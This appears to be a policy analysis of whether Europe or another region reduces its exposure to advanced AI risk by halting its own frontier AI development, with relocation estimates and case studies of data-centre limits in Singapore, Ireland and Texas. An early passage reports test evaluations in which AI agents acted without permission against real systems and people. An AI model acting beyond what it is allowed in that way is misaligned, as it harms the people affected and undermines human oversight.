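# Can a region reduce its exposure to advanced AI risk by regulating when frontier AI is built elsewhere?

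## The question, and where advanced AI is built

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Almost all the companies that train them, known as frontier developers, have their headquarters in the United States or China. Governments elsewhere have blocked chatbots, limited data centres, set safety requirements for models offered in their markets and required licences to export the machines that make AI chips. Several American states have also passed their own laws.

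It is hard to tell how much such rules protect the people who live under them. A country could forbid all training of advanced AI on its soil, enforce the ban perfectly, and still suffer a cyberattack that someone on another continent prepared with a foreign model. A country with no AI industry could write a rule that changes how a company in San Francisco tests its next model, and people in other countries would benefit too. Economists call such effects spillovers, and here the term means any effect, good or bad, that AI activity or regulation in one jurisdiction has on another.

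A region's exposure is the expected harm to its people and institutions from advanced AI, wherever anyone builds or uses it. A region can be a country, a bloc such as the European Union, or a state inside a federation.

Most of the concern is about three risks. Misuse means a person, group or government using a model to attack computer systems or make weapons, especially biological ones. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably correct, interrupt or shut down an AI system. Concentration of power means whoever holds the best AI gains lasting economic, military or political dominance. This last concern is greatest for artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work, and says it could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or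 earlier, though this estimate is quite uncertain.

All three risks cross borders. An attacker can strike from anywhere with a network connection, and travellers can carry a pathogen between countries. An AI system that escapes its operators' control can reach any machine on the internet, wherever its developer is based. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, and two frontier developers each published accounts of AI agents acting without permission against real systems and people during tests. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites these accounts and reports that the institute alone recorded nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs. Concentrated power affects other countries through trade, military pressure and dependence on foreign suppliers. More ordinary harms, such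 as a hiring tool rejecting the wrong applicants or a hospital system misreading scans, mostly stay local, and local rules can address them fairly well.

Open-weight models further weaken a region's control. Anyone can download and run these models because their parameters, the numbers learned in training, are public. A regulator can order a company to block local users from its website, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have already copied. Open-weight models do lag behind closed ones. *Leading AI companies*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that the best open-weight model for cyber tasks in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, a hacking skill that a developer keeps on its own servers will become available to almost anyone within about half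 a year.

### Where the developers are

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts "notable" models by country, using a list that Epoch AI curates by hand on grounds such as state-of-the-art results, historical significance or heavy citation. For 2025, the United States had 50, China 30 and South Korea 5, while Canada, France, the United Kingdom and Hong Kong had one each. OpenAI alone accounted for 19, Google for 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba for 11. The country figures are rough, since a model counts for a country if even one author of its paper works at an institution there, and a single model can count several times. Notable models are also not necessarily frontier models. Still, the counts show clearly enough that notable models come mostly from the United States and China. A cruder tally in Keynes's November 2026 newspaper column, *Where is Europe's AI boom?*, fits this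 pattern, with one European model among the top 64 large language models.

Of the companies that Schwab and colleagues place below the frontier, France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere are the two most likely to prompt an objection, because both train and release general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. This is the EU AI Act's term for models that can perform many different tasks and that other companies can build into many products. Schwab and colleagues classify models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. They take their threshold from California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025, which reserves the term "frontier model" for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. On outside estimates as of 30 July 2026, neither company had passed it. The EU AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25 operations, above which it presumes that a GPAI model carries systemic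 risk.

A fixed number of operations is a crude test, because frontier training runs keep growing and a company could cross the threshold while remaining well behind the leaders. In Mistral's case, though, capability measures give the same result. Negele and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that Mistral's most advanced model trailed the best American and Chinese ones by 6 to 12 months. Mistral's model scored 75.3 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, against 88 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Newer models have since replaced both, so the scores show only the gap at that time. Cohere has merged with Germany's Aleph Alpha, and the Rzeczpospolita article *Tak UE przegrywa walkę o sztuczną inteligencję?* put the merged company's expected value at about $20 billion. Mistral's and Cohere's models could still cause harm, because a model that trails by a year can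 do roughly what the best models could do a year ago.

Google DeepMind is harder to classify because it is based in London but has an American parent. Negele and colleagues leave it out of their European count, Stanford HAI credits its research to Google in the tally by organisation, and Schwab and colleagues, who go by headquarters, list the United Kingdom among the jurisdictions without a frontier developer. This treatment seems right about who controls the company, but it understates what British law could do to the staff and offices in London if a government chose to use it.

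A host state is one where frontier AI developers are based, so it can command them directly. A middle power has no frontier developer but has some influence as a market, a supplier or a rule-maker. The United States and China are host states, while the EU, Japan, Brazil and Australia are middle powers in this sense. Middle powers have to govern models whose development they cannot license.

### Where the computers are

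Computing power is the easiest AI input for researchers to locate. Negele and colleagues estimate that the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing performance, China 14 per cent and the EU nearly 5 per cent. They caution that the underlying dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of AI supercomputers and over-represents government machines.

Estimates from 2026 are little changed. *Tomorrow's market today*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, cites figures from the think tank Bruegel of about 5 per cent for the EU and around 78 per cent for the United States. Semafor's *Europe at risk of AI-driven irrelevance* reports on a warning from a group of policy thinkers, who give 5 and 80 per cent. The best check on these figures is the chip-import explorer in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which starts from customs records and domestic production instead of a list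 of known sites. It puts 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips that China makes itself.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined appear to hold less computing power than one cluster that Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. China is also a host state, but it has far less hardware than the United States. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

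Pilz and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that a cluster's location does not determine who uses it, since many clusters are open to remote customers through cloud services. Ownership is about as lopsided as location. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A data centre in Spain may therefore run an American model, and a European company may train its own model on rented chips in America. Europe's 5 per cent is a rough proxy for its share of frontier progress and could be too high or too low, especially since Europe also supplies researchers and chip-making machines.

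AI use is distributed quite differently. Europe has roughly twice as many monthly users of large language models as the United States, according to figures from the investor Prosus and the data company Dealroom, reported in The Decoder's *Europe's AI paradox is record adoption that funds foreign ecosystems*. Prosus invests in European technology and would gain from the policies it recommends, so the figure deserves some caution. Even if Europe had half as many users as reported, it would still use a great deal of AI while building very little of the best of it.

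### Three parts of exposure

That mismatch is the reason to split exposure into three parts:

- **H** is harm from development at home, such as an accident during training or testing in a local laboratory, or the theft of a dangerous model from a local data centre.
- **U** is harm from use at home, whoever built the model.
- **X** is harm that reaches the region from development or use abroad.

Total exposure is H + U + X. An attack from abroad counts under X even if the attacker used a model from the victim's own country, because no rule on local use would have stopped it.

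Now suppose that the region halts frontier development on its own territory. H disappears. U stays as it was, since people go on using foreign models. The effect on X depends on two quantities. The first is s, the region's share of world frontier progress, because the halt can withdraw no more than the region was contributing. The second is r, the share of the restricted work that relocates, meaning that it moves to another jurisdiction instead of ceasing. (Climate economists call the same thing leakage, when a carbon tax drives a steel mill abroad and the emissions go with it.) If the region contributed s and a fraction r of that carries on elsewhere, world progress falls by s × (1 − r), and X falls by the same fraction:

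Reduction in exposure = H + X × s × (1 − r)

As an illustration with invented numbers, let H = 2, U = 8 and X = 90, so that total exposure is 100 units, and let s be 5 per cent and r be 60 per cent. Then s × (1 − r) is 0.05 × 0.4, or 2 per cent, and 2 per cent of 90 is 1.8. The halt removes these 1.8 units plus the 2 units of H, or 3.8 units out of 100.

A market rule, by comparison, would let foreign developers sell in the region only if they meet certain safety duties. If the rule makes these developers 5 per cent safer everywhere, it reduces U and X by a total of 0.05 × 98 = 4.9 units and leaves H unchanged. If they comply only for products sold in the region, the rule reduces only U, by 0.4 units.

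| Rule (invented numbers) | H | U | X | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 8 | 90 | 100 |
| Halt to home development | 0 | 8 | 88.2 | 96.2 |
| Market rule, developers comply worldwide | 2 | 7.6 | 85.5 | 95.1 |
| Market rule, developers comply only locally | 2 | 7.6 | 90 | 99.6 |

The ranking should not be taken as a finding, because the halt would beat the worldwide market rule if relocation were below about 36 per cent and the other figures stayed the same. The limited effect of even a perfect halt seems more robust for a region with a small s and a large X. With no relocation at all, the halt in this example would remove 6.5 units.

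### What the formula assumes

The weakest assumption is that X moves in proportion to frontier progress. A 2 per cent slowdown delays all future models by about a week for every year of progress, rather than preventing 2 per cent of them, and the value of that delay depends on how defenders and regulators use it. The assumption also fails if the region's developers mostly repeat what others have already done. Stopping a laboratory that is a year behind may not slow the frontier at all, however many chips it owns. The effect could also be larger than proportional if the region supplies some input that developers elsewhere cannot easily replace.

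The assumption that U stays fixed looks safer for Europe, because its users already buy models from abroad. *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (European Commission, 2026), which summarises the views of more than 100 experts, calls non-frontier models "an imperfect substitute" for frontier ones. Users who prefer frontier models would keep buying them from abroad. U might rise a little if a halt removed a careful local supplier and its customers moved to a careless foreign one.

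The share of work that relocates, r, cannot exceed 1, but r can exceed 1 as a measure of danger if the work moves to a place with weaker security or looser testing. In the example, an effective r of 1.5 would raise X by 2.25 units, more than the 2 units saved at home, and the region would be slightly worse off than if it had done nothing. It would break even at an r of about 1.44.

Exposure also leaves out benefits. A halt that removes 3.8 units of expected harm might deprive the region of medicines, wages or cyber defences worth far more or far less than that harm, and the formula does not show which.

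### The kinds of rule

Governments can choose from five kinds of rule, each of which affects a different part of the sum. Limits on development, including limits on the data centres where it happens, reduce or eliminate H and affect X only through s and r. Limits on use, such as a ban on a particular chatbot, affect U.

Conditions on market access affect U directly. They can also affect X through the Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules abroad either because companies apply them worldwide (the de facto form) or because other legislatures copy them (the de jure form). These conditions may not cover internal use, which is a developer's training, testing or use of a model inside the company before or without public release. A model that is never sold can still cause harm, but it may never be subject to a condition of sale.

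Controls on inputs, such as export licences for chip-making machines, affect X by making frontier development abroad slower or costlier, but only regions that supply something scarce can use them. Agreements between states are meant to change s and r. The more of the world's frontier development the members host, the closer their joint s is to 100 per cent, and the fewer places restricted work can move to.

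## Europe: what a halt to its own AI development would change

If European governments banned all training of frontier models on their territory and every company obeyed, Europeans could still use foreign models. This thought experiment isolates what a region achieves by restricting only its own AI development.

The harm from development at home (H) is probably small. A European model that trails the leaders by 6 to 12 months adds little danger when the leaders' models already exist, and an attacker who wants an open-weight model can download a stronger Chinese one. Most of the possible gain from a halt would therefore come from reducing the harm that arrives from abroad (X). That gain depends on how much Europe contributes to the frontier (s) and how much of that contribution would relocate (r).

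### What Europe contributes

The most direct measure is the number of notable models a region produces. Europe produced 2 of the 95 that Stanford HAI counts for 2025. The United States and China account for nearly all the training compute in the same database, according to a chart by Dror Poleg with data up to August 2026. Negele and colleagues thought the gap between Europe and the leaders was more likely to widen than to close, because leading models were beginning to help develop their successors.

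Europe's share of computing power is a little larger, at about 5 per cent. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project on Europe's future with AI, projects that this share will rise to 8 per cent in 2028 and fall back to just above 5 per cent by 2031. European capacity would grow from 2 to almost 21 gigawatts in the five years to 2031, but capacity in the rest of the world would grow about as fast.

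The same forecasters argue that hosting more chips in Europe would probably not change the world's total, because chip makers already produce at close to full capacity and can sell everything they make. In their alternative scenario, Europe triples its share to 15 per cent, and about 9 of the 10 extra percentage points come out of the American share. If Europe halted instead, the chips it turned away would go mostly to the United States, so r is close to 1 for hardware. The forecasters allow that the speed of grid connections could raise or lower the total somewhat. Negele and colleagues put the average approval time for a new European data centre at about 48 months, so moving the chips elsewhere might bring them into use sooner.

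Capital is even scarcer. According to Negele and colleagues, investors put more than $35 billion into AI start-ups worldwide in the first half of 2024, and about 6 per cent of it went to companies in the EU. Science|Business' *State of AI 2025* puts the EU ahead of China in private AI investment but far behind the United States, where the total for 2025 was $285.9 billion, according to The Next Web (2026). Mistral raised €1.7 billion, or roughly $2 billion, in its September 2025 funding round, according to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026). *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) estimates that a cluster of 100,000 AI chips, the normal unit of frontier computing in 2026, costs three to five billion dollars, which is more than Mistral's entire round.

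Companies can move abroad, as chips can. The Draghi Report, a 2024 review of European competitiveness cited by Negele and colleagues, found that 30 per cent of Europe's "unicorns" (start-ups worth over a billion dollars) moved abroad between 2008 and 2021, mainly to the United States and mainly for funding. These companies left without a ban forcing them out, and a ban on AI developers' main activity would presumably drive a much larger share of them abroad.

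Europe looks stronger when measured by its AI researchers. In 2022, about 8 per cent of the world's top AI researchers worked in continental Europe and another 8 per cent in the United Kingdom, compared with 12 per cent in China and a majority in the United States. Negele and colleagues take these figures, which are getting old, from a tracker of authors at the most selective conferences. A broader 2025 count by Stanford HAI, which excludes China, finds about 120,500 AI authors and inventors in the eight EU countries it lists and 220,520 in the United States. These eight countries therefore have over half as many AI specialists as the United States, but they train almost no frontier models. According to Negele and colleagues, this is partly because most of these specialists apply basic methods, while the few who can build advanced systems are scattered across many small hubs.

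Europe's record in published research is stronger still. It produced 11.1 per cent of the world's AI publications in 2024 and received 19.5 per cent of citations, compared with 12.6 per cent for American work and 20.6 per cent for Chinese work. These shares are surprisingly high for a region with 2 per cent of notable models, and they should be discounted somewhat. Stanford HAI could not assign a country to 39 per cent of the publications. Frontier developers also keep their most valuable methods secret, and 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 were released without their training code. Citations measure influence on open science, most of which could continue under a halt that covered only the training of large models.

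Estimates of s therefore range from about 2 per cent, measured by models, to nearly 20 per cent, measured by citations. The low end seems much more accurate for progress over the next few years, because money and chips limit what European researchers can do with their ideas.

### Google DeepMind

This changes somewhat if "Europe" includes Britain and Google DeepMind counts as British. Google is one of the world's leading AI developers, and a halt that Britain joined would stop frontier work at DeepMind's London headquarters, which an EU-only halt would not affect.

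The size of this correction is hard to estimate, but it has an upper limit. Crediting all twelve of Google's notable models for 2025 to London would raise Europe's total to at most 14, or 15 per cent of the world's 95. That is certainly too high, since Google also has large AI teams and most of its computers in the United States.

Relocation would also be unusually easy, because Google could reassign projects to its American offices and keep the same employer, code and chips. Some researchers would refuse to leave London, and Google would lose time replacing them. A British halt would probably slow frontier development more than an EU halt, but most of its effect would last only until Google had reorganised.

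### The argument that AGI does not need Europe

Between 2019 and 2022, contributors to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, argued about whether the EU mattered for the governance of AGI. *Collection of work on 'Should you focus on the EU'* (MichaelA, 2022) lists thirteen pieces from those years. The question was practical for many contributors, who were deciding whether to take jobs or fund projects in Brussels.

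The sceptics pointed first to Europe's small share of AI companies, investment and researchers. They cited a count of 74 AGI projects worldwide, of which only 10 were in the EU, and those were far from the best funded. They added that AGI might come out of military or intelligence research. The United States has agencies such as DARPA that fund speculative defence technology, while the EU leaves defence to its member states and has no equivalent. If AGI came by this route, neither European companies nor European rules would have much influence on it.

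These arguments still accurately describe who builds frontier models. But they were made about the relevance of EU policy in general, where they are weaker because the EU can also act through its market, whatever it builds. They apply more directly to a halt, because if Europe contributes little to AGI, withdrawing that contribution delays AGI very little.

Michael Aird also set out the other side in *Reasons why EU laws/policies might be important for AI outcomes* (2022), a short post he described as quickly written and outside his expertise. It lists three ways AI development inside the EU could matter: a European developer might take the lead, it might follow closely enough to affect how the leader behaves, or AGI might arrive when there are roughly three to ten important developers, one of them European. Aird found the third fairly plausible. He noted that people in his circle thought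 a European leader very unlikely, but he wasn't sure he had seen anyone analyse the question carefully.

The best support for Aird's caution is that successful companies are hard to spot in advance. DeepMind was a small London start-up in 2010, and few people would have picked it as a future leader. A more recent case is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model briefly matched the best American model in February 2025. A halt would remove whatever chance Europe has of producing another such company, which forecasts based on current shares tend to miss.

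The chance of a new European outlier like DeepMind seems smaller than it was in 2010, when a start-up could work near the frontier with a few dozen people and modest hardware. DeepMind needed much more money as it grew, and Google bought it in 2014. A new company would face the same need sooner, because each cluster costs several billion dollars, and it would probably end up with American owners or American computers. A halt might stop the company in time, or might only make it turn to the United States sooner.

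Others in the debate stressed that Europe trains many researchers who go on to work for American developers. Universities would still produce these researchers if model training halted, and graduates would have one more reason to leave. But the number of AI researchers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, according to Stanford HAI, and by 80 per cent in the last year alone. If that continues, some of the people who lost their jobs in a halt would stay in Europe and do other work, and r would be much lower for researchers than for chips.

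A European halt could also matter as an example. Aird's post discusses several ways European policy spreads without market pressure: foreign legislators copy it, it changes what seems normal, or others learn from it as a trial. He thought the EU was a good testing ground partly because Europe is unlikely to lead, which lowers the stakes. But that makes a European halt a poor example for the US and China. Each hesitates to stop because it fears the other would carry on, and a halt by a region in distant third place does not show them how to deal with that fear. It might still help campaigners elsewhere argue that a halt is legally workable.

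### Whether AGI will come from today's methods

The argument so far has assumed that the current frontier companies are on course to build AGI. One title on MichaelA's list calls the EU's importance "conditional on AI trajectories", and the effect of a European halt also depends on how AI develops.

Today's developers rely on scaling, or training broadly similar models with more computing power and data. If scaling is enough to produce AGI, AGI will most likely appear where most of the computing power is. Europe 2031 forecasts that the United States will have a little under 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power in 2031, so if scaling is enough, a European halt would be close to irrelevant.

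Yann LeCun, a French computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is the best-known critic of this view. He argues that large language models, which learn mainly by predicting text, will not reach human-level intelligence, and that machines must learn how the physical world behaves to plan in it. If he is right, today's frontier developers may be spending most of their money on an approach that will not reach that level, and the idea that does could come from a region with no frontier developer.

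The main evidence for scaling is that it has kept working. Negele and colleagues cite research that finds GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 about as much as GPT-4 improved on GPT-3, although many small releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later improvement less visible. Stanford HAI's 2026 report finds that training compute has continued to rise and that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

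However, the same report cites Epoch AI's projection that developers could use up the available human-written text between 2026 and 2032, and finds no definitive evidence that machine-generated text can fully replace it in the first stage of training. The model OLMo 3.1 Think 32B came close to xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, largely because its developers selected their data more carefully. AI systems also remain uneven in ability. In spring 2026, Stanford HAI observed that AI could win a mathematical olympiad but could not tell the time.

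Lists of things AI cannot do have gone out of date quickly, sometimes within months, and a small model catching up with a large one does not show that small models can reach a new capability first. The case for scaling looks stronger now than when the forum posts appeared, but it is a case for continued progress. Whether that progress will reach AGI without some new idea is still open.

If LeCun is right, a halt would cover more AI development. Europe's share of researchers and citations would then be a better guide to s than its share of chips, and s might be 10 or 20 per cent. But r would probably rise too, because a team that needs only a few hundred chips can move to Montreal or Singapore much more easily than one that needs a power station.

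The law would also be harder to write. A halt would probably use a threshold of training compute, like the EU AI Act's 10^25 operations, because regulators can count chips and electricity. A new method might need far less compute, and even current methods can stay below the threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that two models it places near the 2025 frontier, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 operations to train. For this reason, the paper proposes restricting some AI research as well as large training runs, with interviews and whistleblowers to detect violations. A European government that wanted to stop an unconventional route to AGI would have to police research in a similar way, which is much more intrusive than licensing data centres.

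### How much time a halt could buy

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone "might buy around six months" before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

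The six-month figure is a rough judgement rather than the output of a model. Industry analysts cited by Negele and colleagues give it some support, putting the Chinese lag at three to six months in 2025. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 per cent on Stanford HAI's comparison, which might suggest a shorter lag, although a gap in scores does not convert directly into months.

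There is also a reason why the pause could last longer than the lag. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that advances in two ways, through its own research and by picking up ideas from the leader. In symbols, the follower's monthly progress is

own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

where δ is the fraction of the gap that borrowed ideas close each month, about 0.11 in Gan's example. When the leader stops, the gap shrinks and the second term shrinks with it, so the follower slows down as it approaches. In the example a follower six months behind needs twelve months to draw level. This should not count as a second estimate. Gan takes both the six months and the twelve from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chooses the model's parameters to match. What follows from the fit is that the follower would at first owe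 81 per cent of its progress to the leader. The mechanism is plausible, and it means that the six months of Scher and colleagues could be too low.

Europe is not the leader in AI development, so halting its own work would not delay the frontier. In Gan's model, ideas pass only from the leader to the follower, so the leader would not slow down if the follower stopped. A pause by the leader, by contrast, would delay the frontier until the next developer caught up.

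That is too strict, because American developers read European papers and hire European graduates. A more generous approach is to convert the earlier s × (1 − r) into days. The table shows how much later the world would reach a given level of AI after a one-year European halt. The values of s come from the shares above, and the values of r are assumptions.

| Europe's share of frontier progress (s) | No relocation | Half relocates | 90 per cent relocates |
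|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (share of notable models) | 7 days | 4 days | 1 day |
| 5% (share of computing power) | 18 days | 9 days | 2 days |
| 15% (all of Google's models credited to London) | 55 days | 27 days | 5 days |

Evidence on chips and companies supports the right-hand columns, and evidence on models supports the top row. An EU halt would then delay the frontier by between one day and about a week for each year it lasted. Even in the most favourable cell, which needs Britain to join and nobody to move, the delay is less than a third of what Scher and colleagues expect from an American pause.

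A temporary halt would achieve even less, because developers would make up some of the lost time after restarting. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers a laboratory that pauses while its stock of chips keeps growing. It restarts with more computing power than it would have had at the same stage without the pause, so it moves faster and its final delay is shorter than the pause. European developers who restarted after a year would benefit in the same way, and they could also use whatever the leaders had learned in the meantime.

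A European halt would be worth much more if the American and Chinese leaders had already stopped. The "next developer" in Scher and colleagues' second estimate could then come from Europe, so European restraint would help determine how long the American and Chinese pause could last. Mistral's lag of 6 to 12 months seems inconsistent with their estimate of a couple of years, but Gan's mechanism may reconcile the two, because a developer that owes most of its progress to the leaders would slow down sharply once they stopped.

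### What Europe would give up

A halt would gain a few days, so even fairly modest drawbacks matter. The first is a loss of expertise. Governments need people who know how developers train and test frontier models, which people mostly learn on the job. Europe already has too few of them in public service, and a halt would shrink the pool further. Negele and colleagues report that the EU AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, started with a budget of €46 million. That is less than half of the £100 million that Britain gave its AI Security Institute, though the EU office has a larger jurisdiction and stronger powers. Germany has no such institute, and many of the German scientists who could staff one work in Silicon Valley or for foreign institutes.

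This drawback is easy to overstate, however. Negele and colleagues attribute the shortage inside government more to a lack of political will than to a lack of talent. Britain assembled its team within three months by exempting it from the usual hiring and pay rules, and the institute tests American models. A European government could do the same during a halt, and researchers laid off by Mistral would be obvious candidates.

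Lost influence is harder to replace. Europe 2031 argues that foreign governments and companies will hesitate to cut off a continent that holds a meaningful share of the world's AI computing power, and fear of being cut off is behind many calls for Europe to build its own frontier models. A halt might also weaken Europe's position in negotiations. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that a council of the United States and China would run at first, with seats later for states that have significant power or "specific leverage over AI development". The Netherlands would keep some leverage through its chip-making machines, but Europe could no longer offer to stop its own development in exchange for restraint elsewhere. Its 5 per cent share of AI computing power is already little to bargain with, though.

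A European halt could do more harm than good if it also stopped safety research in Europe. Delay is useful mainly because it gives people more time to learn how to control AI before each new level of capability arrives. In Gan's model, a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the risk at every later level by about 64 per cent, and the extra week of research from a one-week delay cuts it by about 2 per cent. The estimate here treats all countries' safety research as one common stock, a simplification that Gan does not make. If Europe does 2 per cent of that research and a year's halt ends it, the lost safety knowledge cancels out the benefit of a one-week delay. If Europe does more than 2 per cent, the halt makes things worse.

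A government could avoid most of this by exempting safety research, much of which needs only existing models that anyone can download. But some safety research involves training new models close to the frontier, for instance to test whether a safety method still works on a more capable system. Exempting that work would let some frontier training continue as safety research, while banning it would lose some of the research that the delay was supposed to make time for.

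## Singapore, Ireland and Texas: local limits on data centres

The European estimate had to assume what share of projects would relocate, because no European government has tried a halt. Several governments have limited data centres, however, which makes it possible to see what happened to the projects they turned away. Most of these limits were imposed because electricity, land or water was short, and were not meant to slow AI. They are still the most common real restriction on any of AI's inputs.

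### Singapore and Johor

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019. Janil Puthucheary, a minister, later told Parliament that data centres were "intensive users of water and electricity", as iTnews Asia's *Singapore's new data centre rules may not fulfil local demand* reported. According to The Edge Singapore, the country added 768 megawatts (MW) of capacity between 2015 and 2020, or about 150 MW a year, and the pause capped the total at about 1,400 MW.

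The pause did not immediately stop data centres from opening, because sites that already had approval went ahead. Three commercial data centres opened in 2021 and Google's third opened in August 2022, and the property consultancy JLL expected one from Meta in 2023. The government lifted the pause in 2022, but it attached efficiency requirements and stayed selective. In May 2024 it announced plans for at least 300 MW more capacity, according to Linklaters' *Singapore announces at least 300 megawatts increase in data centre capacity*.

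Data centre capacity in Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore, grew quickly in the same years. The research firm DC Byte (2024) put it at over 1,500 MW in February 2024 and said that most of the growth had come in the previous three years. The total in early 2021 was therefore probably below about 750 MW. Later in 2024 another research firm, BMI, estimated more than 1,800 MW, according to Borneo Bulletin's *Singapore's data centre investment prospects dim, says report*. DC Byte's total includes sites under construction and early-stage plans, as BMI's probably does, and much less capacity was actually running.

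The evidence linking Singapore's pause to Johor's growth is mostly timing and the judgement of market analysts. DC Byte and BMI both attribute the growth partly to the pause. Bernama's *Moody's Ratings* (2024) reports that the credit-rating agency Moody's does too, pointing to companies such as GDS, a data-centre operator that invested about $3 billion in two Johor sites. The same shift seems to be happening again. In August 2026 Singapore provisionally awarded 200 MW of new capacity, far less than applicants wanted, and Business Today's *Singapore’s Capacity Constraints Steer Data Centre Growth In Malaysia* (2026) reports that Fitch Ratings expects much of the unmet demand to move to Johor.

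But the pause can't explain all of Johor's growth. At 150 MW a year, Singapore would have added about 450 MW in three years, less than a third of Johor's total in early 2024. The gap may be smaller than these figures suggest, because demand might have grown faster without the pause and some of Johor's planned sites may never open. Still, Johor had other attractions, including cheaper electricity and labour, plenty of land and water, and a direct fibre link to Singapore. The Indonesian island of Batam is also close to Singapore, yet BMI put its capacity at 285 MW, less than a sixth of Johor's.

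Johor therefore had room for everything Singapore turned away, which fits a relocation share (r) close to 1 but doesn't prove it. The pause may well have done what Singapore wanted, since a data centre in Johor uses Malaysian water and electricity. But it probably had almost no effect on Singapore's exposure to AI risk. Someone who stole a dangerous model from a server in Johor could use it against Singapore as easily as if they had stolen it in Singapore.

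### Ireland

Data centres use about 22 per cent of Ireland's electricity and roughly half of the metered electricity in and around Dublin, according to Philip Lee's *Re-balancing the digital bargain*. In November 2021 the energy regulator told grid operators to connect a new data centre only if doing so was consistent with the needs of the electricity system. The regulator denied that this was a moratorium, but the law firm William Fry thinks it amounted to one in practice (*CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*).

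In December 2025 the regulator replaced this near-ban with conditions. Data centres above about 10 MW must provide on-demand power generation on site or nearby, and new renewable generation equal to at least 80 per cent of their annual electricity use (DLA Piper, *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy*, 2026). Grid operators must also consider whether the proposed site is in an area short of power (The Irish Times, *New data centres must generate and supply electricity to wider market*, 2025).

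There seems to be no public count of where the Irish projects went during those four years. The revision suggests that such limits tend to end with conditions on energy. Ireland reopened to developers who could supply their own electricity, and Singapore reopened to those with efficient buildings. Neither condition concerns what the computers are training, so even a strict limit of this kind would stop restraining AI once developers solved the power problem.

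### Texas

Texas matters more to frontier AI than Singapore or Ireland because it is one of the largest data-centre markets in the United States, where most frontier developers are based. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a connection to the state's main grid and said none could move forward until the audit was complete. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) gives the "safety and quality of life" of Texans as the top priority. The same day, ERCOT, the grid operator, stopped its first group study of large power users and paused approvals to switch on data centres of 75 MW or more.

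The order may not have applied to about 50 counties outside ERCOT's region or to sites that generate all their own power, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). Abbott partly closed these possible gaps on 21 September, when he told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits to data centres, according to Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting* (2026). A site that burns gas for its own electricity generally needs an air permit even if it isn't connected to the grid.

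The permit halt lasted eight weeks. Abbott lost re-election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who had campaigned for a moratorium, and the regulator was issuing permits again by 16 November. One went to SpaceX for a $24 billion data centre, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. The grid pause seems to have continued, as National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted it. In early December ERCOT had answers to its questions for 95 per cent of the audited projects, and the audit was due on 10 December, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). Hinojosa has promised a new moratorium from 19 January 2027 until the legislature passes new protections.

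So far developers have mostly responded by hurrying or by planning their own power plants, as Tom's Hardware's *Texas lifts freeze on 1,800+ data center projects in Greg Abbott U-turn* describes. It is too early to say how many will leave the state. Not every paused project could relocate, because many of the projects in ERCOT's queue would never have been built anywhere. The queue held requests for 474 gigawatts (GW), about five times the highest demand the Texas grid has ever met. When ERCOT sorted the requests in September, it conditionally placed 66.4 GW in its top tier and excluded 302.2 GW from the study.

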